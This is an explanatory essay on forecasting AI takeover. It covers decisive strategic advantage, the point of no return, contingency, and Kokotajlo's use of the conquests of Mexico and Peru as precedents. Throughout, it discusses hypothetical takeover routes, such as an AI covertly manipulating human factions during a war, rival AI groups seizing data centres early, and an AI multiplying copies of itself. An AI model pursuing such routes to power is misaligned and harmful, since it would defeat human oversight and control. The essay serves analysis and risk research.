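# Would an AI takeover hinge on single events, and how fast could a decisive advantage arise?

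## What it means for a takeover to be contingent or inevitable

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, a set of AI systems or a small group of people using them gains control that existing human institutions can no longer reverse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects that whichever state or company first develops sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everybody else while keeping the AI in check. The second expects humanity to lose control of the AI, either suddenly, when a system that had seemed cooperative turns hostile, or slowly, as people hand over economic, political and social functions. The third expects AI to do a great deal of human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order, so takeover is hardly a concern for this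 camp.

Forecasters who take the problem seriously disagree about whether the outcome would depend on single events, such as a theft, a defection or one decision in a crisis, or would result from deeper forces regardless of such events. They also disagree about how quickly anyone could gain an advantage that nobody else could undo.

Whether a takeover would hinge on single events and how fast a decisive advantage could arise are linked questions. If control always goes to whoever has the most resources, a forecaster can estimate the earliest date of a takeover by tracking how fast each party's resources grow. But if a single event can decide who gains control, a party may come to command factories, armies and ministries that it neither built nor bought, and its advantage may become decisive much sooner than growth in total resources suggests. Single events can also hurt the attacker, since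 the discovery of a plot can ruin an attempt that had looked strong.

### Advantage, takeoff and the point of no return

The debate's central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A party could have such an advantage without using it, so Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, separates the question of whether an AI project will get the advantage from the question of whether it will use it to form a singleton. "Singleton" is Bostrom's word for a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

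A party might have a decisive advantage and not use it, because it has moral objections, is cautious, or doesn't realize it has the advantage. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a human group to act on it. Attitudes to risk are part of the reason. A member of Grace's group pointed out that a government facing a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of being destroyed would probably decline the gamble, while an AI system with no aversion to risk might accept it.

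Great capability does not guarantee a strategic advantage. Grace imagined an AI program so good that all its running copies together outperform humanity. If thousands of firms and governments each control some of the copies and use them for their own ends, no single party gains the power to dominate the others. Grace considered this the usual result when a new technology arrives.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Its speed matters to Bostrom's argument because a fast takeoff widens the gap between projects. A rival that starts a little late may still have a far less capable system when the leader's reaches superintelligence.

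The outcome may become final well before anyone sees a defeat. The point of no return is the time after which the losing side has no realistic chance to reverse the outcome. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that this is the date people should try to predict. He had career planning in mind, so he defined it more narrowly as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly.

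In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman system is still locked inside a secure environment, but its developers do not know how to align it, meaning how to make it pursue the goals they intend. Other groups will soon finish their own systems, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. The only defence against those systems would be another system that nobody can trust. The developers have already lost, even though the conquest might take years. Kokotajlo also described a world in which fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In another, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will listen to warnings.

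In the persuasion example, no party has to hold a decisive strategic advantage when the chance to change course disappears. A party can also hold the advantage for a while, do nothing with it, and lose it as others catch up. The two terms therefore mark different dates and need separate forecasts. Kokotajlo added that influence over the future might be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. In that case the "point" is a period of time, and there may be no single event that decided the outcome.

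### Who, when and whether

An outcome is contingent if it would probably have been different had one particular event gone differently. It is robust if it would probably have come about by some route even if any one event had gone differently. A robust outcome is not inevitable, because it can still fail to happen if several things change together or if people make a sustained effort to prevent it.

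Whether an outcome counts as contingent also depends on how finely one describes it, as an invented case shows. Four companies each own an AI system that could try to seize control of their country within the year. Each attempt has an even chance of success, the attempts are independent of one another, and the first success ends the contest. The chance that somebody takes over is then

1 − (1/2)⁴ = 15/16, or about 94 per cent.

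Suppose a company called Aster moves first, in March, and wins. A fire in its data centre in February would have changed who rules and delayed any takeover until a rival was ready. But three companies would have remained, and the chance that at least one of them succeeded was 1 − (1/2)³, or about 88 per cent. The winner and the timing were therefore contingent, but a takeover by some company was robust.

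The takeover in this example is robust mainly because the attempts are independent. If parliament could have passed one law in January that shut down all four systems, the takeover would have been contingent on that vote. The number of contenders also matters. If Aster had been the only one, the fire would have prevented the takeover. To call a takeover robust, a forecaster therefore has to show that there are several routes to it and that no single event would block them all.

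The philosopher William MacAskill has done most to bring this vocabulary into discussions of the long-term future. His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* assesses historical events by the states of affairs they bring about. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it lasts, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is the extent to which it depends on a small number of specific actions. His example of high contingency is *Jane Eyre*, because if Charlotte Brontë had not written it, nobody would ever have written that precise novel. His example of low contingency is the extinction of the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo. MacAskill guesses that if the hunters who killed the last of them had spared them, other hunters would have killed them later. The extinction has lasted some 12,000 years and will never end, so an outcome can be extremely persistent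 but hardly contingent.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder later formalised the scheme to estimate how much of a state's value to credit to a particular decision. They multiply the three factors and express contingency as a fraction. If a state of affairs lasts for a time T, and would have held for a time T′ of that period without the event, its contingency is 1 − T′/T. In the Aster case, if AI rule of any kind would last a thousand years and a rival would have needed six months longer, rule by Aster's system has a contingency of 1, because no other event would have produced it. Rule by some AI system has a contingency of only about 0.125, nearly all of which comes from the one-in-eight chance that the remaining companies would all have failed. The fraction is more informative than calling the takeover "contingent" or "robust", but its accuracy depends on the guess about what would have happened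 otherwise.

That guess is hard to check. MacAskill's main historical case is the abolition of slavery. Rob Wiblin said on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that MacAskill thinks the best research suggests abolition was not inevitable, even though it now feels that way. The historians MacAskill cites disagree with each other. Christopher Brown regards the organised British antislavery movement as an accident that might easily never have occurred, while David Eltis holds that a general tide of liberal thought in north-western Europe made abolition at least very likely. MacAskill concedes that the question is difficult because abolition happened essentially once, in a single global wave, so nobody can compare it with independent cases. A takeover of the whole world would be even harder to judge, since nobody could study even one case beforehand.

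MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives reasons to think that who wins matters, as well as whether a takeover happens. He puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than half if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If no successor arose on Earth, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. On those guesses, preventing human extinction mostly affects who occupies the region, and much less whether anyone does. An AI that displaced humanity would probably build a civilisation too, so calling that outcome bad requires judging its civilisation worse than a human one. This is the same kind of judgement as preferring American to Chinese hegemony, or the reverse.

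Such differences could also last. Past rulers died and could not fix their successors' values. MacAskill describes how a dominant power might instead train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. He compares this to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, although the ball always settles in some slot. In the terms used here, the slot is contingent, even though it is robust that the ball will settle in one.

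### The assumption that a taker must outweigh the world

People who doubt that a small party could take over often argue from total resources. Kokotajlo summarized this argument from claims he had heard Grace and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, make, though his wording is blunter than what Christiano wrote himself. In Kokotajlo's summary, one party can take over the world only if it has more power than the rest of the world combined. It must therefore start out very large, as the United States or China would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An explosion of AI capability in one place could produce that growth, but the explosion would more likely be spread across many places.

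In a guest section of Grace's notes, Christiano observed that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through one country or coalition during a war. A small group with better technology will still do further research more slowly than everybody else combined, unless its technological edge outweighs its smaller size. The group also has a reason to sell or lease its technology, which is more useful the more widely people can use it. The group has less reason to do this in a war, since sales may strengthen an enemy, but allies still share technology until at most a handful of factions remain. Anyone who expects AI to give a small group a decisive strategic advantage must therefore explain why AI would be unusual.

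Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need an abrupt jump in productivity, to something like 10,000 times its previous level, to outcompete the rest of the world. He acknowledged that even then the team would have the equivalent of ten trillion dollars, a modest fraction of the world's yearly output, which was close to eighty trillion at the time. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. The multiple depends heavily on the starting budget, so a project that spends a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold gain to reach the same level.

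Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrased a related argument about rivals: sudden jumps in technology are rare, one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, and coalitions will form to counterbalance the leader. Clock-time leads, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current position, also matter to this argument.

A member of Grace's reading group objected that an AI project would not need half the world's output. Controlling a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough, and a project that stole wealth faster than the world economy grew could eventually come to dominate it. Christiano answered that the project would then have to be better at theft than the rest of the world. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, so an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets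 confiscated than to get away with seizing anyone else's. But he allowed that if the value of different resources changed very fast and unexpectedly, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent.

Few people dispute that a party with more power than everyone else combined could take over if it chose to, but they disagree about whether it would need that much. The coalition argument assumes that the rest of the world will combine in time and against the right party. In a later comment on Grace's notes, Kokotajlo described a takeover in which that doesn't happen. Human factions fight a world war while an AI advises one of them or manipulates events behind the scenes, and the AI is somehow in charge when the fighting stops. Such an AI would not have to outproduce humanity, because human armies would do most of its fighting. As evidence that conquest can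 work this way, Kokotajlo cites the conquistadors, especially Hernán Cortés in Mexico.

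## Cortés in Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with roughly 500 men. On 13 August 1521 the Aztec ruler Cuauhtemoc surrendered to him in the ruins of Tenochtitlan, an island capital of at least 200,000 people. Kokotajlo (2020) used the case in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to argue that a small AI could take over the world without overwhelming power. How far the case supports this argument depends on how the Spaniards won and how easily they might have lost.

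In *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (2016), the anthropologist Ross Hassig gives dates and force sizes for nearly every stage of the war. He had argued earlier, in *Counterfactuals and revisionism in historical explanation* (2001), that the best counterfactual changes as little as possible and changes something nobody at the time could have predicted. Cloud over Normandy might have ruined the D-Day landings, but it makes a weaker counterfactual because both sides watched the weather and would have changed their plans. Hassig also warned that the Mexican record is thin. Chroniclers recorded what happened more reliably than why, and almost nobody wrote down which options the Aztec leaders considered and rejected.

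### From the coast to the capital

Cortés led the third Spanish expedition in three years. The Maya had driven off the first in 1517, inflicting devastating losses. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, authorised Cortés to explore and trade, then grew suspicious and tried to replace him, but Cortés sailed just before the governor reached the harbour. Hassig puts the force at about 450 men. Cortés left a third of them in a fort at Vera Cruz and marched inland in August with about 300 Spaniards, 40 or 50 local warriors and 200 porters. *Moctezuma's Revenge* (Wilson, 2024) gives about 600 soldiers for the same march, so estimates of even this basic figure differ by a factor of two.

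If Velázquez had moved faster to replace Cortés, a more obedient captain would probably have explored the coast and gone home. The expedition would probably also have ended early if the many men who wanted to return to Cuba that summer had got their way, but Cortés tried the ringleaders for treason and scuttled his remaining ships. Several participants described the quarrel, so there is good evidence that the expedition nearly turned back. We can infer little from it about whether a fourth expedition would have followed.

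On 2 September Cortés reached Tlaxcala, a confederation of four provinces that was slowly losing a long war against the Aztecs. In the fighting that followed he lost more than 45 Spaniards and nearly ran out of food. Hassig thinks attrition alone would soon have destroyed him, and that the Tlaxcalans, rather than Cortés, proposed the alliance that saved him. The Tlaxcalans had a tactical reason to want Spanish help, since armies in central Mexico had similar weapons and could rarely break each other's lines. Spanish crossbows, guns and light cannon could tear a gap in a formation, but the Spaniards had too few men to exploit it, while Tlaxcala had enough.

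The Tlaxcalan commander wanted to go on fighting, but the rulers overruled him during their own power struggle. If they had let him continue, Cortés and his men would probably all have died. The claim that the Spanish were militarily vulnerable is well supported, since even Spanish accounts describe wounded men and dwindling supplies. The explanation of the rulers' motives is Hassig's reconstruction.

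A doubtful source can spoil a counterfactual, as the massacre at Cholula shows. In October, Cortés gathered the city's nobles in a courtyard and massacred them. The Spaniards wrote that his interpreter, Marina, had uncovered a plot to kill them with the help of a hidden Aztec army of 50,000. Hassig does not believe this, because most Aztec men were in the fields at that season and three days were too few to raise an army. The Spaniards also reported concealed pits with sharpened stakes, which were a European defence against cavalry in a country that had no horses. If there was no plot, it makes no sense to ask what would have happened had Marina not heard of it. In 2001 Hassig explained the massacre as Cortés securing his supply line and punishing his new ally's enemy. By 2016 he thought the Tlaxcalans had probably prompted it.

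Cortés entered Tenochtitlan on 8 November 1519 and seized its ruler, Moctezuma, six days later. In Hassig's account, he then governed through his captive for eight months. The Aztecs had enough elite warriors at hand to keep Cortés out, so letting him in was at least partly a political choice. If Moctezuma had refused to let him in, Cortés would have had no hostage and no foothold in the capital, but nobody can say how close Moctezuma came to refusing. According to Kirkus Reviews, the historian Matthew Restall traces most of the story of Moctezuma's submission to a letter from Cortés to the king of Spain. Restall portrays Moctezuma as a canny strategist who thought he could use the Spaniards to strengthen his own rule.

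### Narváez, the massacre and the flight

In April 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed at Vera Cruz with orders from Velázquez to arrest Cortés. Narváez had nineteen ships and more than 800 soldiers, according to *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521*, Weapons and Warfare's repost of Hassig's essay from the *What If?* collection. Cortés left 80 Spaniards in the capital (200 in Kokotajlo's summary) and took 266 to the coast. He beat Narváez at the end of May, mostly through bribery and treachery, and absorbed his army.

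A less gullible Narváez could easily have captured Cortés. This is among the better-supported counterfactuals, because it changes only one man's judgement and because the losing side's account survives in a legal complaint against Cortés. His capture would have ended his career in Mexico, but Narváez would still have been there with more than a thousand Spaniards.

While Cortés was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado blocked the exits of the main ceremonial courtyard during the festival of Toxcatl and slaughtered the unarmed celebrants. An estimate made decades later put the dead at 8,000 to 10,000. The city rose against the Spaniards. If Alvarado had not attacked, the revolt might have come later or not at all. That would probably have helped Cortés, though it is unclear how much longer he could have ruled through a hostage.

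Cortés returned on 24 June with about 1,300 Spaniards and 2,000 Tlaxcalans, and the Aztecs trapped him inside the city. Moctezuma was already dead when Cortés broke out around midnight on 30 June, under cover of a thunderstorm. More than 860 Spaniards and over a thousand Tlaxcalans died. Fewer than 500 Spaniards escaped, and they lost their cannon.

Days of fighting followed on the road to Tlaxcala. Traditional accounts credit the Spaniards' escape to the battle of Otumba in early July, which they won when a few horsemen charged and killed the Aztec commander. Hassig does not single out Otumba. He argues that the Aztecs missed their chance on the night of the flight itself, when few if any Spaniards would have survived an immediate and continuous attack on the column. The survivors also needed a refuge. They reached Tlaxcala on 11 July, and it saved them a second time by reaffirming the alliance.

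### Smallpox, the lake fleet and the siege

Narváez's fleet had brought smallpox, which reached the Valley of Mexico in mid-October 1520. Hassig estimates that it killed about 40 per cent of central Mexico's population within a year. Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahua, died of it after about eighty days in power, so Tenochtitlan had three rulers in less than six months. The disease also hurt Cortés's side by killing Maxixcatl, his main supporter among the rulers of Tlaxcala, which strengthened a rival who had fought the Spaniards.

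The death toll is in dispute. Robert McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe in the Conquest of Mexico* quotes a sceptic who denied that any such catastrophe took place in 1520. It is also harder to judge how the war would have gone without smallpox than how it would have gone if Narváez had been more careful, because removing an epidemic changes the situation of every city and army at once. Without the epidemic, Cuitlahua might have used the winter to secure the loyalty of wavering cities. But Hassig points out that the farming season had already kept Aztec armies at home that autumn.

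Cortés set out for the valley again on 28 December with about 600 Spaniards and 10,000 Tlaxcalans. A claimant to the throne of Texcoco, the empire's second city, joined him and the reigning king fled, which gave the attackers a base on the lake. There they assembled thirteen brigantines, sailing ships about 40 feet long with a small cannon each, and launched them on 28 April 1521. Hassig thinks Cortés had little hope of starving Tenochtitlan without the ships, because the city depended on canoes for food and water.

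The assault began on 22 May. Three armies advanced on the causeways, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 indigenous soldiers. The indigenous soldiers totalled 60,000 to 75,000, slightly below Kokotajlo's range of 80,000 to 200,000 allies. Spaniards made up no more than one per cent of the besieging force, and Hassig thinks indigenous leaders probably commanded the large formations.

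On 30 June the Aztecs feigned a retreat, and Cortés followed them across a gap in the causeway that his men had not filled. Four warriors were dragging Cortés away when a soldier named Cristóbal de Olea killed them and died in the fight. The Aztecs captured 68 other Spaniards and sacrificed them. Most of the allies went home, apparently expecting the Aztecs to win. They came back only after the Spanish camps had held out for several days.

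Hassig regards this as the most likely turning point of the war, because only one soldier would have had to be absent. Cortés had three lieutenants but no clear second in command, and his men were already divided. Several chronicles describe the trap and the captives. It is an inference that the allies would have stayed away if Cortés had died, but a reasonable one, since they returned only when they saw that he had not lost.

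Supply shortages also nearly decided the war. Hurricanes closed the Gulf to Spanish ships from about July, which Cortés knew but his allies apparently did not. By the end, gunpowder was so short that Cortés let a soldier build a catapult, but it could not throw stones higher than itself. Hassig wrote in 2016 that a few more weeks of fighting would almost certainly have turned the war against the Spaniards. In 2001, however, he had used the same shortage to argue that firearms were not essential, because the Spaniards attacked again after losing their cannon in 1520 and still won after running out of powder in the last weeks. Since one careful historian drew opposite conclusions from the same shortage, any single counterfactual about this war deserves little weight.

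### Kokotajlo's four lessons

Kokotajlo considered Cortés alongside Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. He concluded from the three cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even with a minuscule fraction of the world's resources and only slightly better technology and strategic and diplomatic cunning than its opponents. He thought this could happen even if the force knew very little about the place it was attacking and its members were fighting one another.

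Kokotajlo did not think technology was enough to explain the victories. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them, given them all his equipment and left, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did. He guessed that the Spaniards' other advantage was experience. They had already invaded other societies, while the Aztecs had never faced invaders from across the ocean.

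If that is right, an AI could take over without swarms of self-replicating machines. Better software for drones, missile defence, cyberwar and propaganda might be enough, combined with about the same advantage in cunning that Cortés had over the Aztecs.

Kokotajlo had relied on Wikipedia and said he was not a historian. He then decided to read the histories of Mexico and Peru that William Prescott published in the 1840s. He wrote down his predictions first so that he could not simply fit the new facts to his old view.

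| Prediction about Mexico | Confidence | Kokotajlo's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed Cortés's allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Correct, though Prescott gives no totals |
| He would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Correct |
| He would find written evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Between ambiguous and wrong |
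| Cortés knew much more than Aztec leaders about earlier European contacts | 90% | Probably correct, but less clearly than expected |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish arms and tactics worse than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Correct |
| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Steel armour mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | Wrong: horses came first, and the lake ships may have been necessary |

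On the second prediction, Kokotajlo judged that Cortés's chance of success without disease was definitely above 10 per cent and possibly above 50. Cortés had controlled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived, and the Spaniards themselves had provoked the revolt. The epidemic also weakened Tlaxcala, and Cuauhtemoc seemed about as capable as the king he replaced.

Kokotajlo followed good practice by recording his predictions in advance, and he scored them candidly, but the scores are weak evidence. He graded himself, some of the predictions were about what he would come to believe, and a reader complained that the criteria were vague. He also took the answers mainly from Prescott, whose telling of the story many historians now reject.

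### The disease objection

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI forecasting, had objected to Kokotajlo's explanation. Citing Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, he argued that Old World diseases were the main cause of the conquests in the Americas and that technology and strategy had little to do with them. He noted that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs. Africans already had immunity to those diseases. If disease caused the conquests in the Americas, the lesson about AI would concern engineered pandemics and have little to do with clever diplomacy.

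Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories, and that most of the soldiers on both sides in Mexico were indigenous, so it hurt both sides there. He added that if disease had cut the Aztecs' strength by 90 per cent, the example would still suggest that a small force with modest advantages could conquer a region 1,000 times its size in a time of chaos, rather than the 10,000 times he had previously implied. He thought this conclusion almost as striking, because civil wars and other upheavals are common.

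Barnett answered that when nine-tenths of a society's people die, its chain of command collapses and it more or less ceases to exist as a society, rather than simply keeping a tenth of its strength. He later granted that the Aztec death toll was nearer 40 per cent, but added that many survivors would have been disabled, and that people who did not know what caused the disease would have blamed one another.

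Kokotajlo partly conceded by adding a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." After reading what he called three giant history books, he withdrew the caveat and declared his original claims correct. The three were a book by Prescott, a history of the Portuguese and Mann's *1493*, which Barnett had cited for the opposite view.

The dates partly support Kokotajlo. Barnett had assumed that the diseases were endemic when Cortés arrived, but in Hassig's chronology smallpox reached the valley eleven months after Cortés entered the capital. Smallpox therefore cannot explain the first alliance with Tlaxcala or the capture of Moctezuma. In his reposted essay, Hassig also rejects depopulation as a sufficient explanation, since the epidemic devastated the Aztecs' enemies too.

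But by July 1520 Cortés had lost the capital and most of his army. His successful campaign began after smallpox had killed a king, while the king's successor was still trying to secure his tributaries. Wilson goes further, arguing that Cortés was not a big threat to the Aztecs before the epidemics. Kokotajlo was therefore wrong to drop the caveat for Mexico, even if he is right that Cortés had some chance without the disease. The early months show that a small force could seize the centre of an empire, but not that it could keep it.

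### An indigenous war with Spaniards in it

In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) argues that it is misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. The conquistadors framed the story that way, and Prescott and many later writers followed them. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians reviewed, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war, in which peoples such as the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they found them useful. Restall now thinks that even the phrase "native allies" is misleading, because local leaders often formed the alliances themselves. According to HistoryNet, he considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was extraordinarily lucky and survived a civil war among indigenous peoples.

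The written sources favour the Spaniards in other ways. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) examines the belief that the Mexicans took the newcomers for gods. Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's former chaplain, was one of the first to claim this in print, in 1552, and he had never been to the Americas. Kokotajlo had already dismissed that story. The broader bias in the sources affects his argument more, because many of the scenes that make Cortés look cunning come from Cortés and his companions. Townsend's later book *Fifth Sun* relies instead on accounts in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. Not Even Past describes these accounts as coherent sources that historians long neglected.

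Some of his four lessons hold up better than others under this criticism. The claim about resources holds in a changed form. The Spaniards ended up ruling although they were about one per cent of the force that took the city. But the coalition as a whole could match the Aztecs, so a tiny force did not beat a far larger one. The Spaniards were also less cut off from home than Kokotajlo suggested. Ships kept bringing men and powder, and Cortés's Spanish force more than doubled before the siege. Weapons and Warfare, which reposted the rest of Hassig's essay, says about 2,000 Spaniards were committed to the war, roughly four times the number who first landed.

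If the Tlaxcalans proposed the alliance, used the Spaniards to break Aztec lines and prompted the massacre at Cholula, much of the strategy was theirs, which weakens the claim about Cortés's cunning more than the others. The dates of his campaigns, which do not depend on his boasting, are still evidence of skill. Until late 1520 he fought almost entirely outside the local war season, which ran from December to April, so most of his enemies' men were farming. He also kept his allies fighting without telling them that his supplies were about to stop.

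The Spaniards overcame their ignorance of Mexico mainly with local help. Marina interpreted for them, and the Tlaxcalans knew the empire's politics. Kokotajlo was surprised by how much Aztec leaders knew about Cortés from the start, so better information does not always decide such a contest. The Spaniards also won despite fighting one another, though the mutiny at Vera Cruz, Narváez's expedition and a later plot in the valley could each have ended the conquest.

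A further objection concerns speed. Restall calls it a myth that the Spaniards completed their conquest in the sixteenth century, since fighting and negotiation went on long after 1521. Kokotajlo replied to a similar criticism from a reader by arguing, in effect, that the point of no return can come long before the invaders have full control. This is fair in principle, but it does not place that point in August 1521, when around a thousand Spaniards stood among tens of thousands of armed allies who could still have turned on them. It probably came later, as more settlers arrived and the Spaniards subordinated the peoples who had helped them win.

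The conquest of Mexico is decent evidence that a party with a small share of total power can end up dominant by joining a conflict between larger ones. It is poor evidence that superior cunning alone would be enough, or that such a party could succeed without a larger society behind it. An AI system might have an equivalent of the ships from Cuba if it could run more copies of itself, but that would depend on who controlled the computers.

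### An attempt made too early

The economist James Miller draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same war. He thinks the Aztecs could have beaten Cortés if events had gone slightly differently, but had no realistic chance against determined European colonisation in the long run. In his view, Cortés did not wait for better odds because he wanted to conquer the Aztecs himself, and waiting would have risked letting another European do it first.

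Several groups of AI systems could face the same pressure. Each might grow stronger relative to humans by waiting, but a rival group might meanwhile seize poorly defended resources such as data centres. A group that feared this might attack before it could be sure of winning, especially if it had human collaborators. Humans might therefore defeat the first AIs that try to take over, as the Aztecs might have defeated Cortés.

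Miller's first premise is well supported, since Hassig lists half a dozen points at which the expedition could have collapsed. The second is less certain. Hassig wrote in 2016 that Spanish expansion in the region was probably inevitable, and that it hardly mattered whether the conquest came a few years earlier or later. The Maya victory of 1517 did not stop the Spaniards from sending another fleet the following year. But in the *What If?* essay, Hassig imagined that Cortés had died on the causeway. The Aztecs would then have captured Spanish weapons, and perhaps Spaniards to teach them tactics. They would have removed disloyal rulers and won over Tlaxcala. A second invasion in the 1530s would have failed, and Mexico might have survived as an independent state.

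The two judgements are compatible because defenders learn from a failed invasion, whereas a delay alone leaves them unchanged. Miller's inference has the same limit. Defeating the first AIs that attempted a takeover would help for long only if, before stronger AIs tried again, people fixed the divisions and weaknesses that the first ones had exploited.

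## Pizarro in Peru and Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Eleven years after Tenochtitlan fell, Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Inca empire, which was larger than the Aztec empire, with about a third as many men as Cortés had landed. The Inca empire stretched along the Andes from southern Colombia to central Chile. Its leaders had never fought Europeans, so they had no failed invasion to learn from. Kokotajlo used Pizarro's conquest and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of Indian Ocean ports to argue that Cortés's success in Mexico was not a fluke. The details support this argument less than his summary suggests, because the Incas came close to reversing their defeat and Albuquerque never conquered an empire.

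### Two deaths and a civil war

The Inca ruler Huayna Capac died of disease in about 1527, and his eldest son soon did too. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* (2026) says that smallpox may have spread south ahead of the Spaniards and killed both, but that the evidence is inconclusive. It reports that geneticists tested the bones of 13 people from a cemetery in northern Chile and found smallpox DNA in two of them, the first from the Inca realm. This confirms that smallpox reached the region, but not that it killed Huayna Capac, since material from the site dates from anywhere between 1320 and 1680.

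Two other sons then fought over the throne. Cuzco, the capital, supported Huascar, while Atahualpa led a northern faction based in what is now Ecuador. Herring (2015), in *Art and Vision in the Inca Empire*, thinks much of the struggle was a bloodless competition for allies before it grew into a war between large armies. Atahualpa's generals won in early 1532 and captured Huascar a few months before Pizarro reached the highlands.

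If Huayna Capac had lived another ten years, Pizarro would probably have faced a united empire. But Herring finds no evidence that a disputed succession was unusual among the Incas. Pachacuti, whom they remembered as their greatest commander, was a lesser son who seized power during a military crisis. A civil war was therefore likely sooner or later, but Pizarro was lucky to arrive at the end of one.

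### The ambush at Cajamarca

Pizarro entered the highland town of Cajamarca on 15 November 1532 with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. Atahualpa had camped across the valley with an army that the Spaniards estimated at 40,000 to 80,000. About twenty horsemen rode out to invite him to town. According to *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (Covey, 2019), they brought gifts and offered to fight his enemies, and he gave them maize beer, which to the Incas meant that the strangers had become his subjects. Meanwhile, their companions put cannon on a platform in the main plaza and hid horsemen in the surrounding buildings.

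Atahualpa arrived late the next afternoon on a litter, with perhaps 6,000 attendants but without his veteran troops. A friar approached him with a religious book. When Atahualpa rejected it, Pizarro gave the signal, and the Spaniards cut down the litter-bearers and seized him. Herring thinks the Spaniards killed almost the entire retinue, though other estimates are about half as high. Most accounts record no Spanish deaths. Men with swords and lances must have done most of the killing, because the Spaniards had only about a dozen handguns and four small cannon. Kokotajlo's summary instead attributes the retinue's deaths to a volley of gunfire.

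Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) made Cajamarca famous as a battle that revealed Europe's advantages. Covey objects that it was a betrayal in the middle of diplomatic talks. If he is right, it is weak evidence of how 168 Spaniards would have done against an army that expected to fight them. He adds that the Spaniards thought they had taken a noble hostage that day, not conquered an empire. Taking noble hostages was an old Iberian practice that had recently worked on a king of France and a pope. Atahualpa agreed to fill a large room with gold and two more with silver for his freedom.

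This also weakens Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors made ambitious long-term plans that worked. Pizarro's royal contract required him to found settlements on the coast and approach native rulers peacefully. According to Covey, Pizarro sailed without permission, brought fewer men than the contract specified and skipped the settlements to look for Atahualpa. He may have planned the ambush carefully, but he seems to have improvised much of what followed.

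### Why one prisoner mattered so much

The capture was valuable because Atahualpa's subjects went on obeying him. The Spaniards let him hold court in his prison, and he used his authority to collect the ransom. He told his people not to attempt a rescue, apparently because he thought the Spaniards would leave once he had paid them. His three leading generals each had an army, at Quito, Jauja and Cuzco, but none attacked. Herring thinks Pizarro wanted to paralyse the Inca forces, perhaps for weeks. Pizarro gained more than eight months, during which his partner Diego de Almagro arrived with about 150 more Spaniards.

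An attack on the Spanish would probably have killed Atahualpa, and no general had the authority to make that decision for him. He also had no obvious replacement, because his men had murdered Huascar, the one person around whom the rest of the empire could easily have united, while bringing him north. By contrast, the Aztecs eventually stopped obeying Moctezuma while the Spanish held him hostage.

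Historians disagree about whether Atahualpa was really the Inca, as the ruler was called. Covey says that he was a provincial military governor with no legitimate claim, and that Pizarro knew this before Cajamarca. Herring is more sceptical, because this view came from nobles who had fought against Atahualpa and from Spaniards who wanted to excuse killing him. Either way, his generals obeyed him but much of the Cuzco nobility did not. Capturing him disabled one side of the civil war and made the Spaniards potential allies of the other.

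In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a way of getting people to obey. The conqueror defeats rivals one at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next fight. The conqueror also offers a better "Schelling point" than those rivals do, meaning an option people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it too.

Peru fits this description well. After executing Atahualpa in July 1533, Pizarro installed an Inca prince whom the imperial nobility would accept. When that prince died, Pizarro chose another of Huayna Capac's sons, Manco Inca. The Spaniards fought several battles on the road to Cuzco and entered it in November 1533 with indigenous allies and a claimant to the throne. Many people in the city must have seen the Spaniards as one side in an Inca war.

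### Manco's rising and the Inca state that survived it

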